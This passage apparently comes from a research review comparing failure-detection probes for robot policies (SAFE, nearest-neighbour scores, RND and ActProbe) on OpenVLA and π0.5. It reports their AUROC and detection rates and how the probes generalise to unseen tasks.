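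Probes trained on labelled failures provide more direct evidence. In the *ActProbe* experiments, a *SAFE* probe averaged 0.762 on familiar tasks. A nearest-neighbour score on hidden features used the information less well and averaged 0.668. On unseen tasks, the probe's average fell to 0.648 and the nearest-neighbour score's to 0.535, so part of what the probe learned was specific to its training tasks.

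A probe can also miss many failures even when it ranks rollouts reasonably well. In the *ActProbe* study, *SAFE*'s recurrent probe had an AUROC of 0.757 in the first quarter of OpenVLA rollouts on familiar LIBERO tasks. Liu and colleagues tested a version of that probe on the same policy and benchmark, and it caught only about 16% of failures at the chosen thresholds. The two studies used different rollouts and training procedures, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a threshold that is too high could explain the low detection rate despite the reasonable AUROC.

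Huang, Li and colleagues also compared which failures three detectors caught when π0.5 performed simulated household tasks. ActProbe caught most of the failures that the *SAFE* probe or RND caught, and others that both missed. Adding either score to ActProbe would therefore have caught few more failures in that test.
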